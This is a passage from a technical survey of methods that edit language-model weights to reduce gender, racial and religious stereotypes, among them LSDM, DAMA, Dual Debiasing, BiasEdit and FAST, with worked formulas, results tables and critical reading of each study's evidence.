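$$\Delta=(V^*E^\top-W_0EE^\top)(EE^\top+PP^\top)^{-1}$$

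The first factor equals $(V^*-W_0E)E^\top$. The term in parentheses is the correction for each occupation, the target value minus the current one, and $E^\top$ associates each correction with its key. The second factor shrinks the correction along directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys have only two entries, the edit concerns a single occupation with key $k=(1,0)$, and $PP^\top$ is the identity matrix, so ordinary text uses both directions equally. Let $r=v^*-W_0k$ be the correction that would remove the bias completely. Then

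$$EE^\top+PP^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=r\,(1,\,0)\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=r\,(\tfrac12,\,0)$$

The edited matrix adds $\Delta k=0.5\,r$ to the value for this occupation, half of the full correction $r$, because the formula balances making the edit against leaving the outputs for ordinary text unchanged.

A related key $(0.6,\,0.8)$ receives $0.6\times0.5\,r=0.3\,r$, although it was not part of the edit. A key of $(0,1)$, perpendicular to the edited key, receives nothing. The extra $0.3\,r$ is useful generalisation if the related key belongs to "midwife", but a side effect if it belongs to "actress". The change is the same in both cases because the formula depends only on the overlap between keys.

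Using more sentences strengthens the edit. If 20 sentences all produced the key $(1,0)$ and the same correction, the first entry of $EE^\top$ would be 20, and the occupation would receive 20/21 of the correction, or 95%. The related key would receive 57%, so the spillover grows in the same proportion. Conversely, if ordinary text used the first direction nine times as heavily, a single sentence would give the occupation only a tenth of its correction.

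### Spreading the edit over layers 3 to 8

A large change to a single matrix could damage the model, so LSDM divides the correction among six layers, as MEMIT does. It finds the target value at layer 8, the last of the six, and calculates the difference $r^*$ from the current output there. Working upwards from layer 3, it then sets the target for each layer $l$ to

$$\hat m^{(l)}=m^{(l)}+\frac{r^*}{8-l+1}$$

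The fractions are shares of the difference that still remains at each layer, rising from 1/6 at layer 3 and 1/5 at layer 4 to all of it at layer 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the original difference and leaves five-sixths. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of that, which is again a sixth of the original. If each layer fully achieves its target, all six contribute equally. In practice each falls somewhat short, for the reason shown in the example, and the later layers can make up part of the shortfall.

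Every edit changes the activations that reach the layers above. The method therefore collects the keys again at each layer before calculating its update.

### How much bias LSDM removes

Cai and colleagues tested LSDM on five models with 6 to 13 billion weights: GPT-J, two LLaMA models and two Baichuan models. For sentences from Winogender, WinoBias and the Professions dataset, they measured the absolute gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she". Their Winogender and WinoBias figures are therefore not the coreference scores those tests were designed to give. They mainly compared LSDM with ordinary fine-tuning that used the same 5,980 sentences, the same equal-probability target and the same number of adjustable weights.

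The paper gives an average bias reduction of 71.4% for LSDM and 40.6% for fine-tuning, but these figures don't match its results table. Averaged over the table's 15 combinations of model and test, the reductions are about 59% for LSDM and 44% for fine-tuning. LSDM is still better, but its lead is about 15 percentage points instead of 31.

The researchers also reported the sum of the two pronouns' probabilities, to check that the gap had not shrunk only because both became less likely. The sum barely changed in most cases. The clearest exception was LLaMA 7B on the Professions prompts, where the gap fell from 23.96 to 5.69 points while the sum fell from 32.15 to 23.43. The gap fell from 75% to 24% of the sum, so most of the improvement came from balancing the pronouns and a smaller part from making both less likely.

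Seven tests measured general abilities such as common sense, physical reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. In 35 comparisons with the unedited models, no score fell by more than half a percentage point after LSDM. Fine-tuning lowered scores far more in some models. GPT-J's accuracy at predicting the last word was 69.1% before editing, 68.6% after LSDM and 42.9% after fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning lowered LLaMA 7B's accuracy on the same test by only one point.

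These tests show that LSDM left general abilities intact, but they don't measure whether the models still prefer "she" after words like "queen". Losing that preference is the most likely side effect, since the keys for gendered words may overlap with those for occupations.

LSDM reduced the gap on the Professions prompts, whose occupations were in the edited list, by 62% to 76%, depending on the model. For ten gender-neutral occupations left out of the edit, the gap fell by only about a third. The researchers describe LSDM's effect on occupations outside its training distribution as poor.

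### Editing low, middle and top layers

To check the tracing result, Cai and colleagues repeated the edit in other groups of six layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the middle group was layers 13 to 18 and the top group was layers 21 to 26. The table gives the gap between the pronouns in percentage points.

| Model | Test | Unedited | Low layers | Middle layers | Top layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
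| GPT-J | Winogender | 12.30 | 5.20 | 13.56 | 21.04 |
| GPT-J | WinoBias | 19.87 | 9.06 | 12.88 | 28.10 |
| GPT-J | Professions | 23.38 | 7.48 | 12.80 | 23.13 |
| LLaMA 7B | Winogender | 11.25 | 5.81 | 10.30 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA 7B | WinoBias | 19.24 | 6.25 | 10.80 | 21.39 |
| LLaMA 7B | Professions | 23.96 | 5.69 | 12.31 | 18.04 |
| LLaMA 13B | Winogender | 12.96 | 6.29 | 10.68 | 23.68 |
| LLaMA 13B | WinoBias | 19.24 | 9.64 | 11.76 | 29.24 |
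| LLaMA 13B | Professions | 25.50 | 9.80 | 10.57 | 13.54 |

Editing the low layers gave the best result in every row. Editing the top layers increased the bias on Winogender and WinoBias in all three models. The researchers take this as proof that the low-layer MLPs are a major source of gender bias.

That conclusion is not clear-cut, because editing the middle layers reduced the gap in eight of the nine rows. For LLaMA 13B on the Professions prompts, it worked almost as well as editing the low layers.

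Edits to the top layers may have failed because too few attention layers follow them, which is a simpler explanation than an absence of bias there. LSDM takes its keys and targets from the occupation token, and attention has to carry any change from that token to the end of the prompt. After an edit that ends at layer 26 of GPT-J, only one or two layers of attention remain. The search for a target value may then need a very large vector to influence the pronoun at all. Changing the weights to produce such vectors could disturb the same MLPs at other tokens, including the last one, which may be why the bias increased.

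### Finding the gender directions for DAMA

DAMA starts from the other end of the prompt. For "The lifeguard laughed because", Limisiewicz and colleagues record the key at "because", the input to the MLP's output matrix there. They then find three output vectors for the same layer and token, one that makes "he" likely, one for "she" and one for "they". For each pronoun $o$ and prompt $X$, 20 steps of gradient descent look for the vector $z$ that minimises

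$$-\log P_z(o\mid X)+\lambda_1 D_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_2\|z\|^2$$

$P_z$ is the model's prediction when $z$ replaces the layer's output. The first term rewards a high probability for the pronoun. The second uses $D_{\text{KL}}$ to measure how much the replacement changes predictions on unrelated prompts, and the third keeps the vector small.

For each prompt, the researchers subtract the mean of the three pronoun vectors from each one, leaving only what distinguishes the pronouns. They then use partial least squares, a regression method, to find directions along which the pronoun vectors and the layer's actual outputs for the prompts vary together. The strongest directions form the columns of a matrix $B$.

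### Removing a direction by projection

The next step removes everything the layer writes along those directions. The matrix

$$P_c=B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top$$

extracts the part of a vector that lies in the gender directions, and $I-P_c$ keeps the rest. DAMA multiplies the output matrix by it once:

$$W_{\text{new}}=(I-P_c)\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The new matrix has the same size as the old one. Suppose the layer's output has two entries and there is a single gender direction, $b=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Then

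$$I-P_c=I-bb^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

If the layer outputs $(2,1)$ for a prompt about a plumber and $(-1,-3)$ for one about a nurse, the edit changes both to $(0.8,-0.6)$, because the original outputs differed only along $b$. The edit would also make the outputs for "king" and "queen" identical if they differed only along $b$.

Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that, among all matrices whose output has no component along the chosen directions, this one fits the original keys and values best in the least-squares sense. The proof assumes that the trained matrix was already the best fit. Training only approximates this, because it minimises the whole model's prediction error, not one layer's squared error. The theorem also takes the directions as given, so it does not guarantee that they carry only stereotypes.

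In LLaMA 7B, the researchers removed 256 of the 4,096 directions in each of layers 21 to 29. In the 65-billion-parameter model, they removed a quarter of the directions in 20 layers. Removing more directions or editing more layers reduced the bias further but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

### DAMA's results in LLaMA

The table compares DAMA in LLaMA 7B with MEMIT and with LoRA, which fine-tunes small added matrices. Both alternatives used the same nine layers and trained the model to predict a randomly chosen pronoun after each biased prompt. The coefficients come from the regression on people's ratings of professions, and the WinoBias gap is the difference in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

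| Measure | Unedited | DAMA | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype coefficient | 0.235 | −0.005 | 0.209 | 0.144 |
| Definitional coefficient | 0.320 | 0.038 | 0.282 | 0.261 |
| WinoBias gap (points) | 40.3 | 31.5 | 40.5 | 34.4 |
| StereoSet gender score (ideal 50) | 71.9 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 62.9 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 26.1 | 28.9 | 26.1 | 51.1 |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 57.2% | 56.2% | 57.0% | 45.6% |

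DAMA almost entirely removed the stereotype's measured effect on pronouns, even though the professions in this test had not been part of the edit. Perplexity rose modestly, by about 11%, and only one of four tests of knowledge and reasoning showed a statistically significant drop. LoRA reduced the StereoSet score more but almost doubled the perplexity.

The improvement carried over only weakly to other kinds of sentences. The WinoBias gap fell by 22%, and the StereoSet score moved about an eighth of the way to 50. Removing a pronoun preference after "because" evidently leaves much of the model's other gender bias.

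MEMIT had little effect. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that it alters specific key-value pairs, so the edit doesn't generalize to unseen professions. LSDM uses much the same formula and did better, but its effect was also about half as large on unseen professions. The two studies also differ in layers and training targets, so MEMIT's weak result does not show that least-squares edits are unsuitable for stereotypes.

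### What happened to definitional gender

In LLaMA 7B, DAMA removed 88% of the definitional coefficient along with the stereotype. Larger models show the same link between the two kinds of gender:

| Model | Reduction in stereotype coefficient | Reduction in definitional coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 45% | 37% |
| LLaMA 30B | 60% | 50% |
| LLaMA 65B | 26% | 21% |

In each case, the edit removed almost as much definitional gender as stereotypical gender. The researchers had tried to prevent this by leaving words with definitional gender out of the training prompts. But the search for gender directions relies on "he" and "she", so it can find a direction that makes "she" more likely for "nurse" and "actress" equally well, even if only "nurse" appears in the training prompts.

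DAMA damaged some individual predictions by making gendered pronouns less likely. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" fell from 54% to 9%. After "The nurse laughed because", "she" fell from 39% to 5% and "he" rose from 4% to 5%, so the two pronouns are now balanced, but their combined probability fell from 43% to 10%. The regression is based on the difference between the pronouns' probabilities, so part of the fall in both coefficients comes from the model using gendered pronouns less often.

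### Keeping some directions

The follow-up, *Dual Debiasing* (2025), tries to separate the two kinds of gender. It first replaces partial least squares with LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from a set of vectors. If $x$ is a layer's output and $z$ the stereotype signal, LEACE finds the matrix $Q$ that changes the output as little as possible while removing its covariance with the signal:

$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Qx-x\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Cov}(Qx,\,z)=0$$

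The method rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the directions that correlate with the stereotype, and then undoes the rescaling. The data determine how many directions to remove, whereas DAMA needs the number in advance.

Erasing the stereotype would leave definitional gender untouched if the two signals lay in perpendicular directions and were statistically independent given $x$. *Dual Debiasing* proves this but acknowledges that real models are unlikely to meet these conditions. In practice, the method also collects activations for 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen", and measures how strongly each direction is associated with stereotypical and definitional gender. It keeps a direction only if the stereotype's share is below a threshold, which is 0.05 in the main experiments.

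In one layer of Llama 2 13B, definitional gender was concentrated in a few directions with strong associations, while the stereotype was spread thinly over many. Sparing those few directions could therefore protect much of the definitional signal. In each of the 12 edited layers, the method kept 12 to 22 directions and erased 304 to 782. This removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with definitional gender.

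The table gives the stereotype coefficient followed by the definitional one. A good edit lowers the first and preserves the second.

| Model | Unedited | DAMA | DAMA with LEACE | With directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 / 0.311 | 0.144 / 0.205 | 0.118 / 0.171 | 0.128 / 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 / 0.322 | 0.099 / 0.160 | 0.098 / 0.159 | 0.119 / 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 / 0.333 | 0.069 / 0.090 | 0.084 / 0.157 | 0.140 / 0.209 |

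The new method did best on Llama 2 13B, where it retained 64% of the definitional coefficient, compared with 50% under DAMA, but also left 49% of the stereotype coefficient, compared with 41%. In Llama 2 7B, it preserved less definitional gender than DAMA. In Llama 3, it preserved much more than DAMA did but left twice as much of the stereotype, and LEACE alone achieved a better ratio between the two. Keeping directions therefore seems mostly to reduce both the damage and the debiasing, while separating the two signals only slightly better.

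### Translation into languages with grammatical gender

Losing definitional gender matters in translation. German and Czech mark gender in most words for professions, so a translator has to use any clue to gender in the English sentence. *Dual Debiasing* edited ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, and tested whether it translated professions with the right gender.

For Czech, LEACE without protected directions narrowed the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases from 26.3 to 21.6 points, but widened the gap between masculine and feminine cases from 2.1 to 17.7 points. Keeping more directions, with a threshold of 1.00, limited the masculine-feminine gap to 7.2 points and left the stereotype gap at 22.4. For German, the same threshold turned a 3.7-point gap in favour of masculine cases into a 10.1-point gap in favour of feminine ones. Translation quality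 fell only slightly in both languages.

Edits also transferred between languages. An edit based on German prompts reduced the stereotype gap in Czech to 15.1 points, slightly below the 17.2 points with Czech prompts. This suggests that the model uses some of the same directions for stereotypes in both languages. The German-based edit also widened the gap between masculine and feminine cases in Czech to 21.6 points, so the shared directions appear to include definitional gender.

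### Two edits at two token positions

LSDM succeeds in low layers and DAMA in high ones. These results are compatible because LSDM takes its keys from the occupation word, while DAMA takes them from the last token of the prompt.

An edit at "nurse" must act before attention copies the information to later tokens, and an edit at "because" must act after that information reaches it. Both requirements fit the two-step route that causal tracing suggested, and interrupting either step can change the pronoun.

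Neither study tested the other's combination of layers and token. Cai and colleagues moved their edit to higher layers but kept it at the occupation token. Limisiewicz and colleagues varied how many layers they edited, but always started about two-thirds of the way up and did not try the low layers at the occupation token. The layer comparison for LSDM therefore shows where an edit at the occupation token works best, but it does not rule out that late MLPs at the last token hold part of the association.

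### From a successful edit to a storage site

Removing a bias by editing a layer doesn't prove that the layer stored it, because an edit can also override an association stored elsewhere. Suppose a late MLP raises the score of "she" by 2 relative to "he" whenever attention delivers a representation of "nurse". An edit in layer 5 could add something at "nurse" that raises "he" by 2 along another route. The pronouns would then score equally, with the late weights unchanged. Any vector that balances the pronouns satisfies LSDM's search, so the search doesn't distinguish between removing an association and cancelling it.

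Experiments on other behaviours show that this is a practical problem. For example, causal tracing is a poor guide to the best layer for editing a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success in GPT-J, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where a model stores a behavior. They studied truthfulness in attention heads rather than bias in MLPs. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca 7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, and steered them towards truthful answers. This worked much better than steering random heads, which at first suggested that the location mattered.

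Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads was about as effective as fine-tuning the output weights of all heads in the model, but editing random heads was often just as effective. When they edited one head at a time, five of 24 randomly chosen heads matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out in the probes. They suggest that the first comparison favoured the selected heads because it used the same activations for both selection and steering.

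The stereotype edits lack a comparison of this kind. LSDM worked better in some layers than in others, which is better evidence than a single successful edit, but the differences may reflect how easily a change at the occupation token reaches the pronoun. DAMA's result is somewhat more informative about its layers, because projection only removes part of a layer's output. If the late MLPs' output were irrelevant to the pronoun, removing part of it should have had little effect. But these MLPs could still be passing on an association from earlier layers, and the study reports no edit that removed 256 random directions for comparison.

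The bias that remains after an edit is also evidence of where the model stores stereotypes. In Llama 2 13B, *Dual Debiasing* erased about 99% of the covariance between the stereotype and the outputs of 12 late MLPs, but the stereotype coefficient only halved. Some of the remaining bias may come from test professions that the erasure did not fully cover, since the method learned its directions from 219 other professions. The rest must reach the pronoun through other layers, attention, or nonlinear patterns that erasing covariance leaves intact.

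## Trained editors and added modules

LSDM and DAMA calculate their edits from a formula, and both measure gender bias as the balance between "he" and "she". Stereotypes about race or religion can rarely be reduced to a choice between two pronouns, so three studies have tried to edit a model's preferences between whole sentences. One tests existing editors built to edit facts. BiasEdit trains small networks to produce the weight changes, and Fairness Stamp (FAST) adds neurons to one MLP layer.

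### Turning a preference into an edit request

An edit to a fact replaces one answer with a new one, called the target, which is usually one or two tokens long. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, point out that a stereotype has no obvious target. A model may assign a higher probability to "The guitarist looked so cool playing for the audience" than to the same sentence with "nerdy" in place of "cool". The bias lies in the difference between the two probabilities, since neither sentence is a wrong answer.

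To use the existing editors, they split StereoSet sentences after the subject. For example, "The guitarist" becomes the prompt, and the rest of the less stereotypical sentence, "looked so nerdy playing for the audience", becomes the target. For Llama 2 7B, prompts averaged about three tokens and targets about ten. They kept only pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype, which left 929 pairs.

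This conversion changes the goal as well as the length. StereoSet's ideal is a model with no consistent preference for stereotypes or anti-stereotypes, but the edit raises the probability of the "nerdy" sentence with no upper limit. The edit counts as successful if that sentence becomes more likely than the stereotype by any margin, even if the model ends up strongly associating guitarists with nerdiness.

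### Seven editors, one edit at a time

Yan and colleagues compared seven editors on Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 XL. The last three columns of the table are for Llama 2.

| Editor | How it works | Success, Llama 2 7B | Success, GPT-2 XL | Unrelated answers unchanged | Edited sentence beats the stereotype's paraphrases | Its paraphrases beat them too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains one layer on the target | 40.0% | 15.9% | 97.3% | 44.0% | 1.7% |
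| Constrained fine-tuning | The same, with a limit on each weight change | 3.8% | 3.8% | 98.6% | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| MEND | A trained network turns gradients into weight changes | 91.7% | 0.0% | 96.7% | 81.4% | 6.2% |
| ROME | Calculates an edit to one MLP layer | 95.8% | 82.3% | 97.4% | 94.6% | 5.0% |
| MEMIT | Spreads a least-squares edit over several MLP layers | 94.2% | 39.8% | 98.8% | 88.2% | 3.1% |
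| SERAC | Stores edits in a memory and sends related prompts to a second model | 99.3% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 2.8% |
| IKE | Puts examples of edits in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 74.3% | 100% | 0.0% |

MEND, ROME and MEMIT reversed more than 90% of the preferences in Llama 2 and rarely changed answers to unrelated prompts, such as who made the program DiskCopy. They did worse in GPT-2 XL, where MEND never succeeded. (Constrained fine-tuning has identical figures for both models on every measure, so one set may be a copying error.)

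For the paraphrase tests, GPT-3.5 reworded each sentence three ways. The edited sentence usually scored higher than all the paraphrases of the stereotype, but its own paraphrases rarely did. Yan and colleagues conclude that edits hardly generalise to sentences with the same meaning.

That may be true, but the test is strict, because all three paraphrases on one side must rank above all three on the other. A model that ranked the six at random would pass one time in 20. A score near 5% could therefore mean either that the edit failed to generalise or that the model has no preference between the paraphrases.

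### Hundreds of edits in a row

Developers would probably correct biased sentences as they found them, so Yan and colleagues also applied up to 929 edits to the same model. After hundreds of edits, the success rate on previously edited sentences fell to about 40% for every editor tested except SERAC, which stayed near 100%. MEND, ROME and MEMIT also changed many more unrelated answers after about 32 edits.

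Shorter targets raised the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning. After all 929 edits, the rate was 40.4% when the target was the whole rest of the sentence. Dropping less informative words, such as articles and pronouns, from the target raised it to 71.1%. Using the five tokens that depended most on the subject, as identified by a form of causal tracing, gave 53.2%. In all three cases, however, the model kept fewer than 9% of its original answers to unrelated prompts.

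The bias scores of these heavily edited models are hard to trust. Five of the six editors lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 66.9 to between 42.1 and 54.5, but a model that chose at random would also score about 50. The same five lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, from 69.1% to between 38.7% and 50.8%, which is about as good as guessing or worse. The sixth, constrained fine-tuning, preserved the model's abilities but lowered its CrowS-Pairs score by only two points.

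### BiasEdit: networks that produce the weight change

Xu and colleagues designed BiasEdit for pairs of sentences from the start. Like MEND, it uses small editor networks, which work as follows:

1. Run the language model on a batch of sentence pairs and calculate how differently it treats the two sides.
2. Compute the gradient of this difference with respect to the MLP output matrix in each chosen layer.
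3. Pass each gradient to an editor network, which returns a change to that matrix.
4. Add the changes to the weights.

Training adjusts only the editor networks, so that the edited model does well on two losses. The debiasing loss compares the model's predictions for the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_d=D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(x_{\text{stereo}})\,\|\,P(x_{\text{anti}})\big)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(x_{\text{anti}})\,\|\,P(x_{\text{stereo}})\big)$$

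Here $P$ is the edited model's prediction. The loss is zero when the model treats both sentences alike, so an edit that reversed the stereotype would be penalised too. The retention loss compares predictions before and after the edit for StereoSet's meaningless sentence, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys":

$$\mathcal{L}_r=D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{before}}(x_{\text{meaningless}})\,\|\,P_{\text{after}}(x_{\text{meaningless}})\big)$$

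The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_d+\lambda\mathcal{L}_r$, with $\lambda$ between 1 and 5. Xu and colleagues trained the editors on gender, race and religion together. The table gives StereoSet's stereotype score before and after editing, with the change in the language modelling score in brackets.

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 49.4 (−8.8) | 61.6 → 56.3 (−5.1) | 62.6 → 53.6 (−1.9) |
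| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 (−4.8) | 64.2 → 55.9 (−4.4) | 62.4 → 47.4 (−5.4) |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 (−8.8) | 65.0 → 51.5 (−8.6) | 56.1 → 50.4 (−0.0) |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 (−13.4) | 65.0 → 53.5 (−11.8) | 60.9 → 51.1 (−10.0) |

The four older methods in the comparison mostly left much more bias than BiasEdit. Self-Debias, which adjusts the model's output probabilities, did best of the four on gender in Llama 3, but it reached only 65.5 and lowered the language modelling score by 40 points. On CrowS-Pairs, the four models scored between 59.6 and 73.3 before BiasEdit and between 48.9 and 54.9 afterwards.

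Without the retention loss, editing GPT-2 medium for gender lowered the language modelling score by 52.4 points instead of 8.8. Even with it, Llama 3 lost at least ten points in every category, and its accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%. The other three models' scores on general tests changed little.

At test time, the trained editors compute a new edit from each batch of test sentences, so the scores are averages over those edits, not results for one debiased model. Each edited model was apparently tested on the sentences used to edit it. The words that fill the blanks were new to the editor networks, so the networks can compute useful edits for new examples. The scores do not measure whether an edited model treats other sentences fairly.

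### FAST: new neurons in a decisive layer

FAST represents a stereotype as a triple, as if it were a fact. In *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) first look for the layer that contributes most to the biased prediction, using activation patching with a word swap instead of noise. For instance, they replace "doctor" with "nurse" in a prompt about performing surgery, restore one layer's activation at a time from the original run, and measure how much of the probability of "man" returns.

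The layer that recovers the most probability, averaged over many stereotypes, is the "decisive" layer. FAST then adds a small module alongside that layer's MLP. For an input $h$, the new output is

$$\text{MLP}'(h)=\text{MLP}(h)+V'\sigma(K'h)$$

The rows of $K'$ are new keys, and the columns of $V'$ are new values. The module adds 1,024 neurons to the MLP, which already has 3,072 in BERT-base. The original weights stay frozen, so the module can counteract but not remove any stereotype stored in them.

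Training narrows the gap between each biased statement $k$ and its counterfactual $k'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_e=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{k\in\Omega}\big|P(k)-P(k')\big|$$

$\Omega$ is the set of stereotypes to correct, and $P(k)$ is the probability of the object given the rest of the statement. If "woman" has a probability of 0.7 after a prompt about a nurse and 0.3 after the same prompt about a doctor, this pair contributes 0.4.

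Two further losses limit the damage. One preserves the distribution over all words after the original prompt, and the other preserves predictions for simple prompts such as "Mom is". In BERT, training on the gap alone lowered the language modelling score from 84.2 to 66.7. Adding the first of these losses raised it to 86.9.

### Do legitimate differences between groups survive?

A method that makes a model treat mothers and fathers identically could also teach it that fathers give birth. Chen and colleagues built the BiasKE benchmark to detect such errors. It contains stereotypes from six existing datasets, paraphrases of those stereotypes, and facts about the same groups, such as that Christians commemorate the resurrection of Jesus at Easter. GPT-4 generated the paraphrases and facts, and people checked them.

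The Differentiation Score is the percentage of these facts for which the edited model gives the same answer as the original. A later version of the study, *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), renames the benchmark BiaScope and the measure the Retention Score. The table gives the gender results for BERT. INLP, an older method, repeatedly projects out directions that a classifier can use to identify the group.

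| Method | Stereotype score, StereoSet | Stereotype score, paraphrases | Facts about groups kept | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 59.2 | 100% | 84.2 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 59.6 | 57.6 | 75.0% | 83.1 |
| INLP | 56.7 | 54.2 | 66.7% | 80.6 |
| ROME | 60.0 | 58.1 | 97.2% | 84.5 |
| MEMIT | 59.6 | 58.1 | 93.8% | 84.1 |
| Fine-tuning the decisive layer | 48.2 | 48.4 | 52.1% | 62.4 |
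| FAST | 51.2 | 50.8 | 95.8% | 86.3 |

FAST was the only method in the table that removed most of the bias while keeping most of the facts. ROME and MEMIT kept the facts but barely changed the stereotype score. Fine-tuning the same layer with the same data and losses removed the bias but lost almost half the facts, which is good evidence for adding a module instead of overwriting weights.

FAST did less well in generative models. In GPT-2 small it kept 82.1% of the facts, compared with 60.7% to 71.4% for the older methods. In Llama 2 7B it lowered the stereotype score from 66.3 to 55.7 and kept 78.6% of the facts, so about a fifth of the model's answers about real group differences changed.

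The test of facts appears to be small. BERT's gender scores in the first version of the study all correspond to whole numbers out of 48, which would make each fact worth about two points. The facts also mix statements that are true by definition, such as "The mom gives birth to the child", with statistics that a model could misapply to an individual, such as "Females tend to live longer". Any changed answer counts as a loss, even if the original answer was wrong.

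BiasEdit and the study by Yan and colleagues have no equivalent test. BiasEdit's retention loss covers only meaningless sentences, and the unrelated prompts in the other study don't involve social groups. A model could score well on those measures even if it no longer distinguished mothers from fathers.

### Stereotypes outside the edit

Yan and colleagues found that, with most editors, edits about one category of stereotype reversed roughly 30% of the model's preferences in the others. They interpret this as generalisation.

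The pattern looks more like a general disturbance of the model's predictions than the result of targeted edits. MEMIT's edits about professions reversed 35.9% of racial stereotypes, and its edits about race reversed 35.1%. MEND's edits about religion reversed 18.2% of religious stereotypes but 36.4% of those about professions. Since the test included only pairs in which the model had preferred the stereotype, random changes to its predictions would also reverse some of those preferences.

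To test BiasEdit, Xu and colleagues replaced the descriptive words in the test sentences with synonyms. Editing moved the stereotype score closer to 50 in eight of 12 combinations of model and category, including all four for race, but Mistral's gender score went from 48.2 to 58.2. The unedited models already scored between 45 and 55 in eight of the 12 combinations, so there was often little to correct. The edited Llama 3's scores are also within 0.01 points of its scores on the original sentences, which is surprising given that the wording changed.

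BiasEdit reports that its edits also reduced bias when the gender words were swapped, turning "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" into "Boys tend to be more ___ than girls". This check is useful because an edit could succeed on the original sentence just by making "determined" more likely in any sentence.

FAST's paraphrase scores are the clearest evidence of generalisation in the three studies, but the paraphrases stay close to the originals. For example, "Mom is more likely to take care of the child" becomes "Mom is more likely to raise the child". The scores show that the module responds to more than exact wording, but they don't measure its effect on stereotypes that were absent from training.

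### How much the chosen layer matters

Xu and colleagues compared edits to the first three and last three layers. Editing the early layers damaged language modelling more, especially in Mistral and Llama 3. The researchers suggest that these changes spread and grow as later layers process them. Their main results therefore come from edits to one to three layers near the output, although in GPT-2 medium they had traced the strongest MLP effects to early layers, at the group word.

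LSDM, which targets the occupation word, worked best in low layers. BiasEdit's loss covers the whole sentence, so its editors can directly change how late layers predict "soft" or "determined". The best layer to edit therefore depends on what the edit is meant to change.

FAST depends more explicitly on finding the decisive layer, which varies between models. It was the last layer in BERT and GPT-2 XL but the first in GPT-2 small, GPT-Neo and Llama 2. Within BERT, the decisive layer also varied between stereotypes. The last layer was decisive for 69.6% of gender examples from StereoSet and 51.4% of those from WinoBias.

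Chen and colleagues then tried the module in every layer of BERT and got the best results in the last layer. In layers 1 to 5 it barely reduced the bias, and in layers 6 to 10 it reduced the bias but the model lost many facts. They take this as confirmation that the last layer stores the stereotypes. But a module in the last layer acts directly on the prediction at the blank, like the late bias neurons in RoBERTa, so it could work regardless of where the association is stored.

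Adding modules to neighbouring layers brought no clear benefit. In Llama 2, extending FAST from the first layer to the first three barely changed the stereotype score (55.7 to 55.4) but lowered the language modelling score from 86.9 to 81.2.

### Later tests of BiasEdit

BiasEdit has had the most follow-up, and the later results are weaker than the original results. Pan and colleagues tested it as a rival method in their study of neurons that recognise bias. The table shows the effect of editing for gender. The icat scores are for StereoSet items within a single sentence.

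| Model | icat, gender | OpenBookQA accuracy | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.3 → 72.5 | 51.0% → 28.6% | 68.1% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.7 → 51.7 | 77.8% → 58.3% | 96.4% → 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 → 59.1 | 57.8% → 39.8% | 76.1% → 54.6% |

Both accuracy columns are for science questions. On OpenBookQA, Llama 3.2 fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, while Llama 3 8B lost only about two points in the original study. Different testing methods may explain part of this gap. Pan and colleagues report results for one edited version of the model per category across all the general tests, whereas the original bias scores average over edits made for particular batches. The models also differ, since the newer ones were instruction-tuned.

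In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) edited the second-to-last layer of ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They used StereoSet items in which a whole sentence follows the context, such as "He went to college and is a teacher" after "My neighbor is Hispanic." BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score for the targeted category in 72.5% of runs, compared with 35% to 45% for the three other methods they tested. But its effects also varied the most, and they counted any reduction as a success, even one that took the score below 50.

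Chand and colleagues also looked for effects on categories the edit did not target. BiasEdit produced the three largest reductions in untargeted stereotypes, but in one of those runs the language modelling score fell by more than 20%. Across all four methods, the icat score of untargeted categories worsened significantly in 31.5% of tests.

Other papers, including *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), use BiasEdit as a baseline. *BiasGym* (2025) copies BiasEdit's scores from earlier work instead of rerunning the method, so its comparison does not replicate those scores.

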